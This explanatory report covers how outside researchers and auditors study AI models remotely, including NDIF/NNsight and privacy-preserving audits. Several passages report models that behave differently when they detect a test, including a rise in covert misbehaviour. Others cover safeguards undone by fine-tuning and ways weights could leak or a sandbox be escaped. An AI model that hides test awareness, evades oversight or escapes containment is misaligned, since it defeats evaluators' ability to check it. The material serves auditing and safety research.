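# Remote and structured access: how outsiders study AI model weights they do not hold

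## What it means to study a model without holding its weights

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and examine their internals. The strongest models are mostly closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights on their own machines, and customers send in questions and read the answers.

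Outsiders often want more access to a model than a customer gets. A university group may want to trace how a model arrives at an answer, and a government may want to know, before a model is released, whether it would help someone build a weapon. Remote and structured access let these outsiders experiment on a model while a weight holder (a developer, a research service or a government) keeps the weights. The arrangements differ in how much of the model's internals the outsider can see, and in which claims each party must accept from the other without checking.

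### A network of six numbers

A network small enough to work by hand shows what there is to see. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes two intermediate values, h₁ and h₂, and combines those into one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − 1x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 1x₁ + 2x₂)
y = 2h₁ − 1h₂

The weights are the six multipliers: 3, −1, 1, 2, 2 and −1. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes for a particular input. With inputs of 2 and 1, the activations are 5 and 4, and the output is 6. A gradient measures how much a result changes when one weight changes slightly. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.4, four times the change in the weight, so the gradient for that weight is 4. During training, a program computes gradients for a score of the model's errors and shifts every weight slightly in the direction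 that lowers the score.

A language model does the same with billions of weights. It takes in pieces of text turned into numbers and outputs a score for each piece of text that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next piece.

Anyone who copies the six multipliers has the whole network and no longer needs the person who trained it. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that people who hand over information cannot later take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) conclude in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that one bad release decision in one place therefore creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely. The recipient may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues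 (2024) cite several experiments in which fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) with only a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

### Seeing inside without taking a copy

With black-box access to the toy network, a researcher can send in 2 and 1, receive 6, and try other inputs. Grey-box access adds something more, such as output probabilities, the ability to fine-tune, or a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals and filters weakened or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do. White-box access lets the researcher read or change the internals, for example by looking at the 5 and the 4, or by setting the 5 to zero and seeing the output fall to −4.

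A researcher can do all of this without holding the weights. For example, they can send the instruction "set the first value to zero" to a machine on another continent and get back −4 without learning any of the six multipliers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of fifteen auditing techniques, it allows everything full white-box access does except copying the weights.

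Access that lets outsiders study a model can also let them recover its weights. In the toy network, inputs of 1 and 0 produce activations of 3 and 1, which are two of the weights. Weights are harder to recover from real models, but Casper and colleagues warn that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from rebuilding a model. A small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, while certain combinations of weights and activations may reveal the rest.

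The vocabulary is not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as possession of the model's internals, including its weights, whereas remote access is meant to let outsiders study the internals without possessing them. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count access to a version without safety training as black-box, since the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. But ordinary customers don't get such a version, and testers can use it to answer a question they can't answer with the released model, so it fits better under grey-box access.

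Black-box access before release can show a tester whether a model gives usable help with a dangerous task. Without early access, the tester can find out only after release, when everyone else can too. If the model refuses, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or has it and declines, unless they happen to find a wording that gets past the refusal. With access to a version that has reduced safeguards, the tester can distinguish the two cases.

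White-box access can reveal things that a model never puts into words. A model might behave well in a test because something in its processing marks the situation as a test, and its behaviour alone would not show this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read its activations found unspoken signs of such awareness at a rate of 6.5%.

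The difference matters because awareness of being tested can change how a model behaves. In an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on o3, when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo tests models for developers before release, so it has a stake in the argument for deeper access. Anthropic's staff, who have the weights, produced the Mythos figures, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have equivalent tools.

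### Structured access

A file of weights is information that people can inspect and copy, but on the right computer it is also a tool. A developer can therefore let outsiders use a model in certain ways without giving them the weights. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, drew this distinction in 2022, when AI developers were mostly debating which code and models to publish. Shevlane thought that debate overlooked software's role as a tool.

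Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, built by technical and often bureaucratic means. It should prevent harmful use and stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The second aim explains the preference for models that run on the developer's servers, where the user has no local copy to alter and the developer can watch for abuse, change the rules or withdraw access.

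Withholding part of the information about a model does not allow the good uses while blocking the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers therefore released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

An important suggestion for researchers was remote execution, in which an outsider uploads a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane compared this to analysing health records without seeing them, and left open how much of a model's workings the results could expose before an attacker could steal the model. Shevlane also imagined a central host for many developers' models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly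 funded research service, now does something like this for open-weight models.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developers, who decide who may study their products. Shevlane replied that open release does not distribute that power either, since it gives each user the freedom to do as they like with the software but no say over what others do with it. Governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead, including a minimum for outside researchers. That is a fair answer in principle, but the objection stands wherever nobody has set those terms.

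### Which studies need which access

Defining minimum access for researchers requires knowing what they use. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and getting background material such as training data or earlier versions of the model. Researchers' needs varied a good deal by field.

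| Kind of study | Papers | Access it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (what a model can do, and how safely) | 15 | Automated sampling in bulk; related models of different sizes; preferably fine-tuning |
| Alignment (making a model behave as users want) | 19 | Fine-tuning; related models; details of how the developer trained the model |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | Fine-tuning; output probabilities; gradients |
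| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 25 | Reading and changing both weights and activations |

None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied solely on an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send inputs to a hosted model. Their authors had built the model, worked at the organisation that built it, or used an open one. The sample probably understates the problem of access, because it started from the output of five AI organisations, most of which developed their own models. In the interviews, seven researchers, all with primary posts in academia, said that access often decides whether a project happens. Using open models instead did not always help, because some abilities appeared only in the largest closed models at the time.

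Some of this work may be possible without showing anyone the raw numbers. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe, a small program that learns to detect some property from a model's activations, without seeing the activations. One of their interviewees thought it possible to map what happens where inside a model "without actually knowing exactly what the numbers are". But another thought that any such service would reveal the model's architecture, including the number and size of its parts.

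The paper mainly recommends a research API that is functionally separate from the commercial one. It would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and old versions that stay available so that others can repeat a study. Only people who had earned more trust would get the more sensitive access. In 2023, interviewees considered interpretability too immature to support confident claims about safety. Anthropic's use of activations to look for unspoken test awareness suggests that the field has since become useful for at least some such claims, which makes the most sensitive form of access harder to leave out.

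### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than inputs and outputs. Their main reason is that, although one bad answer proves that a failure exists, no finite number of good answers proves that none does, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Black-box testing also hides which component produced a reply, so an auditor can't tell whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter added after it. With gradients, an auditor can compute, rather than guess, which change to an input pushes the model towards failure.

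Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates the difference between black-box and white-box audits. A black-box auditor can check for pandering by comparing a model's replies to self-described liberals and conservatives. A white-box auditor can test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, that is much stronger evidence than the replies alone that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

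In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum, and point out that it tests the system as it would really behave and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They leave open when an audit needs more. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained automated auditors with varying amounts of model access, data and computing power, and found that the amounts needed vary from audit to audit.

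Access to internals added little when estimating whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently. More queries helped more, because the gap between the groups is a property of the outputs. Internals were more useful for detecting lies by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layer, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a single layer. With both the larger sample and the layer, the score reached 0.98.

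Researchers had instructed four open-weight models to tell these lies, and the detectors did much worse on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues report that performance fell from 0.99 to 0.67 with full access and the most data. For some kinds of lie, more access made the detector worse. The result partly supports Casper and colleagues on the value of internals, but a detector trained on one kind of deception does not reliably detect others.

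Developers resist outside access to protect security and trade secrets. Bucknall and Trager record that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, architecture and training method. Charnock and colleagues give these concerns some support. They point to work showing that output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture, and note that a hostile evaluator could use a version without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. While lobbying on the European Union's AI law in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, which is right on the evidence they present.

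To address the security worry, they propose letting auditors work through restricted interfaces or in secure rooms at the developer's offices, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. They add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. These points answer much of the worry, but building an interface that is both flexible and safe was still an open research problem when they wrote.

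### Access in 2026

Charnock and colleagues expanded the familiar range from black-box to white-box access into three access levels, each of which also covers information about the model and time to test it. AL1 combines black-box access with basic information and at least 20 business days of testing. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and fuller accounts of the developer's own tests. AL3 adds activations, gradients and detailed information about training data, with more than 20 days of testing. They judged that developers could already provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

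Other publications from the year also report that outsiders get less access than they could. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), call black-box access typical of most third-party evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that could exist and what developers have put in place. As late as September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that most outside evaluations still gave no access to developers' live internal systems.

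The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports third-party assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", but only "where appropriate". It remains unclear who decides what is appropriate. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from a May meeting held by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no shared working definition of access or of adequate safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) aims to fill that gap.

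### Trust in both directions

Most of this debate concerns the weight holder's risk that someone will steal or misuse the model, but outsiders face risks too. The developer may supply a different model from the one it later sells, or a restricted one that hides the abilities under test. The developer may also record the test questions and train its next model on them, so a good score from that model would mean very little.

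Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem formally. Each side has information it wants to hide (P_M for the model's owner, P_E for the evaluator) and information it needs from the other (R_M for the owner, R_E for the evaluator). A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. This happens when the owner hides the internals that the evaluator needs to inspect, and the evaluator hides its questions while the owner wants to watch the session to check for theft or misuse.

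Their analogy is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test and reduced emissions while it ran. An AI developer would not need detection software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the computers that run the model. Outsiders also struggle to verify a developer's promise not to log the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues report that, for this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions instead of their fully private one.

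A substituted answer can be impossible to detect from outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who receives one query and returns the model's answer to another, chosen to look plausible. Automated auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. They did better once they could see the raw score behind each answer and then some of the internal layers. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial system. The reason the auditors failed probably will, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which query produced it. Activations are harder to fake consistently, though a determined developer could try.

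An outside evaluator has little leverage over a model's owner. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, outside evaluations rested on voluntary agreements, so an owner who disliked the terms could withdraw. They also warned that a badly drafted legal duty to admit evaluators could leave the weights exposed.

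## The National Deep Inference Fabric: a shared service for looking inside open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run white-box experiments remotely on large models. Researchers need it because the largest open models are too big for most of them to run themselves. NDIF has avoided the conflict between owners and evaluators because it hosts only open-weight models, so the owners have no weights to keep secret.

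### Public weights that few people can run

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 GB. To run the model at a useful speed, all of them must fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), but an ordinary AI server with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB. A university group would need at least eleven such GPUs, spread over two servers, and software to split the model between them. David Bau, the Northeastern University computer scientist who directs NDIF, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion weights in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024).

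Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory, but it would also change the model under study. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pilot of a European version of the service, lists the effect of such compression on experiments as an open question.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured how much larger released models were than the models researchers studied. From the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research, they selected 184 papers with experiments on the internals of open-weight language models and related models, and recorded the largest model in each. In 2019 and 2020, the median model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

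The team also compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored below 40%, although much better open models existed by then.

The gap is large enough to hold despite some doubts about the method. All the papers came from one survey's reference list, and when a model had no published exam score, the team estimated one from models of similar size. It is less clear that cost explains the gap, since researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to analyze or because earlier studies used them.

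### One experiment, step by step

In an example from their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues look for where a model represents the landmark that a sentence is about. They use Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the 405-billion-parameter model, with the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Without intervention, the model continues the second prompt with "Paris".

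The model processes text in 32 layers, and each layer outputs a list of activations for every piece of the text. The researcher runs both prompts together and, at the sixth layer, copies the activations at the end of "Colosseum" over those at the end of "Louvre". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model now continues the second prompt with "Rome".

The wording of the second prompt never changed, so the copied numbers must have carried whatever made the model answer "Rome". The researcher can map where that information sits by repeating the swap at other layers and words. A single swap doesn't show which of the copied numbers mattered. Researchers call this technique activation patching.

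They write such experiments with NNsight, an open-source library from the same team. It extends PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers already use. In the current syntax, which the NNsight package page sets out, the core of the landmark experiment takes about four lines:

```python
with model.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[5]
    layer.output[1, end] = layer.output[0, end]
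    scores = model.output.logits[1, -1].save()
```

Python counts from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth layer, the Colosseum prompt is number 0 and the Louvre prompt is number 1. The variable `end` is the position where the landmark's name ends. The third line makes the swap, and the fourth saves the model's scores for the next word after the Louvre prompt. With `remote=True`, the job goes to NDIF. Without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, so they can try a method on a small model before using NDIF to run it on a large one.

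The researcher's computer needs to load only an empty version of the model, which has the names and shapes of all the layers but none of the weights.

### The intervention graph

In the 2024 design, NNsight recorded each operation inside the block instead of running it immediately. It then assembled the record into an intervention graph, which describes the experiment as a network of values and operations.

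Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define it in terms of the model's own computation, which they write as a graph C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows that connect values to the operations that use them and operations to the values they produce. An experiment is a smaller graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows attach it to the model:

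- getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the experiment's operations;
- setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry the experiment's values back into the model's operations.

The toy network from the previous section had activations h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 4 and an output of 6. Suppose an experiment replaces h₁ with a copy of h₂. A getter carries the 4 into the copying step and a setter carries the copy into the final operation, so the output becomes 2 × 4 − 4 = 4. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't use the output to change h₁ in the same run, because h₁ comes before the output.

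NNsight turned the finished graph into text and sent it to NDIF, where it joined a queue for the chosen model. The service's GPUs already held the weights, with each GPU holding one slice if the model was very large. One GPU received the graph and passed a full copy to the others. As the model ran on the researcher's prompts, the service carried out the experiment's operations at the points where the graph attached to the model. It then gathered the values the researcher had marked with `save` and discarded the rest.

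The researcher's computer then downloaded the saved values. For the landmark experiment, these were about 128,000 scores, one for each piece of text in the model's vocabulary. They took up roughly a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 16 GB for the model.

The library has changed since the paper. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a version that could run any code inside the block. According to NNsight's documentation, the library extracts the researcher's code, compiles it and runs it alongside the model. Whenever the code needs a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed that layer. Researchers can now use ordinary conditions and print statements, but they have to use the layers in order. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 gets stuck, because the model has already passed layer 2. Researchers still send their code to the model and get back only the values they save.

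### Many users, one model

NDIF loads one copy of a model for all its users, whereas on a conventional supercomputer each researcher reserves machines and loads a private copy. When the paper appeared, users' jobs ran one at a time on the shared copy. The team planned to combine several jobs in a single run, with each job confined to its own rows of the data.

A user's changes last only as long as their job. NNsight attaches its connections to the model before a run and removes them afterwards, so the next user gets the original model. Users who want to experiment with the weights work on a copy.

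Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own researchers. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher attaches to the model, so sharing a copy is unsafe and each user needs a separate one. A graph made of known operations lets users share a copy safely.

That contrast is weaker now that NNsight also runs researchers' code. The NNsight documentation has a whitelist of the Python modules that remote jobs can use. This can keep honest users from disrupting each other's work, but on its own it would be weak protection against someone trying to break out, because Python offers many ways around such restrictions.

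### How fast it is

The team timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, using a server with four GPUs. With Llama 3.1 8B loaded locally, NNsight was about as fast as three other libraries, taking 0.335 seconds while they took between 0.332 and 0.352. NNsight loaded the model in 6.0 seconds, two of the others were slightly faster, and the third, TransformerLens, took 20.6 seconds.

A further test compared local and remote runs of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The time needed to load a model locally grew nearly in proportion to its size. NDIF had already loaded the models, and communicating with it added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size. Remote runs were faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Since every remote run includes that delay, the advantage must come from skipping the loading. A researcher who has a suitable server and loads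 a model once for a full day of experiments would gain much less.

The third comparison was with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. The two systems ran the model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals had to send activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back, while NDIF edited them where the model was running.

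### Who runs it and who uses it

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF through a $9 million grant, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The money arrives in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of public awards, shows commitments rising from an initial $1.6 million to $6.2 million.

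A team at Northeastern develops the service, which runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In June 2026, it used one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40 GPUs each, according to its front page, *Cracking open AI's black box*. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the large machine has about 1,130 GB in total, enough for Llama 3.1 405B but not for a second model of similar size at the same time.

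NDIF's front page listed the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably users can reach the hot models immediately but have to wait for the warm ones to load. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF has given academics access to much larger models than they could run themselves, but the two largest date from July 2024 and January 2025 and are well behind the newest models.

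Access is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded machines are restricted to people in research and education who have an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone in the world can install the software on their own hardware, and people who don't program can run experiments in a browser through a tool called Workbench. Some open models come with conditions, such as the licence Meta makes users accept before they download Llama. Researchers need the same permission to use these models through NDIF.

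It is hard to tell how much research the service has made possible. The project claimed more than 110 published papers on its front page, while its citation page lists 32. The larger number covers papers that used either NDIF or NNsight, and researchers can use NNsight without NDIF's machines. The team's 2026 neuroscience poster *NDIF* gives examples of studies on how models represent concepts across languages, how they process sentences, and whether they show theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.

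### The European pilot

Heithoff and colleagues tested whether a small university could run the same kind of service. They set up eDIF, the European Deep Inference Fabric, on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers in seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used it between 12 May and 25 June 2025.

On the busiest day, the service received more than 700 requests and handled most of them successfully. Users rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one user estimated more. However, few participants gave feedback (the paper's percentages are all consistent with six respondents), so these results reveal little about the other users, who may have been less satisfied.

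Participants also complained about slow downloads and interruptions. Some waited up to 30 minutes for activation data. Models that the service had split across several GPUs sometimes crashed. The service also wasted memory because two models couldn't share a GPU. For example, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and needs about a quarter of a gigabyte, took up an entire 48 GB GPU.

Participants mostly used GPT-2, which many researchers could run on a laptop, and a model with 8 billion parameters. They only occasionally used the 70-billion-parameter model that the service also offered. This is a small sample of people learning a new tool, but it supports the suspicion that cost is only part of why researchers study small models.

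The team also tried to run eDIF on a supercomputer at another German university, and got it partly working after rebuilding much of the software. Supercomputer users get machines for limited periods, but a shared service has to keep its models loaded all the time, so Europe's existing academic supercomputers can't readily replace dedicated machines.

### What a closed model would need

NDIF has never had to keep weights secret, because the models it serves are open. A user who copied Llama out of the service would have a file that Meta already offers for download. Years of smooth operation would therefore be little evidence that NDIF could protect a model whose weights must stay secret.

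NDIF's designers also hope to extend it to closed models. Bau presented NDIF as a middle way between secrecy and open release, and the NSF-funded service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory use, including safety audits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could technically support the system while keeping their weights secret. At least one developer has already built something similar for its own staff (Garçon, which dates from 2021), but those staff, unlike outsiders, already had the company's trust.

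The most obvious change would be to stop users from downloading the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to model parameters among NNsight's main features. This access is useful and harmless on an open model, but on a closed one, a user could mark the weights with `save` and download them piece by piece. The service would also have to catch experiments that reveal weights indirectly, as inputs of 1 and 0 did in the toy network.

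Bau's main safeguard is a limit on how much data can leave the service. At 60 MB per second, the speed of the connection in the Petals comparison, someone could download 810 GB in under four hours. If the service limited total downloads across all users to 2.2 GB a day, the same download would take a year, giving an attentive operator plenty of time to notice. Bau argues that researchers could still do all their legitimate work, because they can analyse activations on the server and download only the conclusions.

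The European pilot gives some reason for doubt. Its users downloaded large amounts of activation data, partly because eDIF did not support one common kind of analysis on the server. A strict limit would have stopped some of them from working this way, so the limit is practical only if the service also provides better tools for analysis on the server.

A developer would also have to reveal at least part of the model's architecture. NNsight needs the names and shapes of a model's layers before a researcher can write an experiment. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had predicted this problem. A developer could rename or hide some layers, but a researcher must know that a layer exists and how many numbers it produces to change its activations.

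The developer would also be running strangers' code on machines that hold its most valuable file, the model weights, and would need much stronger isolation than a whitelist. The original intervention graph may suit a closed model better than the current design, because a server can check each operation against a list of permitted ones before running anything. Returning to it would mean researchers lose some of the freedom they gained in 2025.

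The developer would also want to know who the users are. Researchers can get a key to NDIF by signing up, and in 2025 eDIF's team was still planning user roles and quotas. With a closed model, misuse is a risk even if users never get the weights. NNsight can fine-tune a model remotely, so a user could remove its safeguards. Anyone can do this to an open model at home, but if someone did it to a stronger closed model, the service would be supplying the harmful answers. Identity checks, contracts and monitoring would reduce that risk but would also make access slower and more selective than it is on NDIF today.

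Finally, someone has to host the model. Bau suggested a neutral party with no commercial interest in it, and named the NSF service as the first. A developer would then have to hand over a copy of its weights, and a host with copies from several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. If the developer hosts the model itself, it doesn't have to share the weights, but the researcher has to send every experiment to the company under study. The researcher would also have to trust that the developer ran the real model, whereas anyone with enough hardware can check this for NDIF by downloading Llama and repeating an experiment.

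## The Christchurch Call pilot: auditing recommendation algorithms without seeing the data

NDIF has no weights to keep secret, but a 2023 pilot was an early trial of remote execution on confidential material. Two companies let outsiders study records of what their recommendation algorithms had shown to users. The outsiders wrote programs without seeing the records, and the companies ran the programs and sent back the results. The outsiders did not study any model weights.

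### From the attack to the pilot

On 15 March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report later concluded that material he found online had helped radicalise him. Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies pledged to work to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies also promised to review whether their algorithms steered people towards such content.

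A recommendation algorithm picks the posts or videos each user sees, based on what that user has responded to before. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* that this might be dangerous because the algorithm learns from people's reactions to items it chose itself, and so may lead them into ever narrower material. They wanted companies to check whether this happens by comparing groups of users who had received different versions of the algorithm. Companies already run such comparisons when they test product changes, but outsiders can't.

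Twitter had published a study of how its algorithm amplified political content, but outsiders couldn't repeat it because most of the data was internal. In January 2022, Twitter announced a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* described a plan to let outsiders repeat the study on synthetic (made-up) data and later, Twitter hoped, on the real data.

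That September, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft turned the plan into the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. They expected the work to take about nine months and cost roughly US$1.5 million, according to the announcement preserved in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). Twitter's machine learning ethics team would host the first test. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined, and was looking for a second platform.

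Elon Musk took over Twitter the following month. About a week later, the company fired all but one member of the ethics team, Business Insider reported. In *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, Luczak-Roesch (2022) thought the project was now unlikely to happen.

The pilot went ahead at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at Dailymotion, a French video site. Microsoft had already mentioned LinkedIn as a place where it might use OpenMined's software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also refers to a collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined's accounts of the audits name only LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

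### How a question reaches the data

The pilot used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source library for the programming language Python. Beers and Toner describe how one audit at Dailymotion worked.

Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title, tags and other details to a measure of how heavily the algorithm recommended it. The company also gave the researchers mock data with the same columns and types as the real dataset but invented values. The researchers used the mock data to write a program that tested whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They sent Dailymotion the program with an explanation of what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the program to run on the real data. The researchers received the answer without seeing any of the underlying records.

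OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* shows the review in more detail, using a log of text from GPT-2, an old open-weight language model. The owner reads the auditor's code and can try it on the mock data. The owner then runs it on the real log, looks at the result and decides whether to release it. The request covers one program and one dataset, so the auditor has to submit a new request to ask a new question.

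In the strictest configuration that OpenMined's *PySyft* describes, no network connects the researcher to the data. An employee carries code to the data and results back to the researcher, and staff read every line of code before it runs.

OpenMined calls its aim structured transparency. Ideally, the auditor learns the answer to an agreed question and nobody learns anything else. Andrew Trask, OpenMined's executive director, and several colleagues set out the idea in 2020 and divided it into five parts:

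- input privacy: the person asking doesn't see the raw data;
- output privacy: the answer doesn't give the raw data away;
- input verification: the person asking can confirm that the data is genuine;
- output verification: they can confirm that the answer came from the agreed computation;
- flow governance: the right people control who can learn what.

The Dailymotion audit used OpenMined's simplest setup, which protected the data but left governance to Dailymotion and gave the researchers no way to verify anything.

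### Why the answers contain noise

Reading the code doesn't catch every leak. Suppose one program counts the LinkedIn users who saw a certain post, and another counts those who saw it and don't work at a particular one-person firm. Both programs look harmless, but if they return 1,204 and 1,203, anyone who compares the results can tell that the firm's owner saw the post.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding measured random noise to each answer. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include one person. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

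Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much including one person's data can change the probability of any answer. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, an answer is at most 2.72 times as likely with the person's data as without it. Someone who was 50% sure that the person was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the answer.

For a simple count, one person changes the true answer by at most 1. The system can then meet the definition by adding a random number x from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero:

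p(x) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b), where b = 1/ε

The average size of the noise is b, and 95% of draws fall within about 3b of zero. At ε = 1, b is also 1, so the count of 1,204 might be reported as 1,203 or 1,206, and will usually be within 3 of the truth. This is accurate enough for almost any research, but the difference between the two LinkedIn counts no longer reveals what the firm's owner saw.

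Repeated questions weaken the protection. If a researcher asked for the same count 100 times and got fresh noise each time, the average would usually be within about 0.1 of the truth, and rounding would give the exact number. The values of ε for successive answers therefore add up, and the data owner sets a limit on the total, called a privacy budget. The system stops answering once researchers reach that limit.

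If 100 count queries share a budget of 1, each gets an ε of 0.01 and noise with b = 100, so 95% of answers fall within about 300 of the truth. The count of 1,204 could come back as 950 or 1,450, and a count of 40 would be lost in the noise. Statisticians have methods that add less noise over many queries in return for a slightly weaker guarantee, but accuracy still falls as the number of queries grows.

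LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. According to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source differential privacy software, LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with the OpenDP library. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets.

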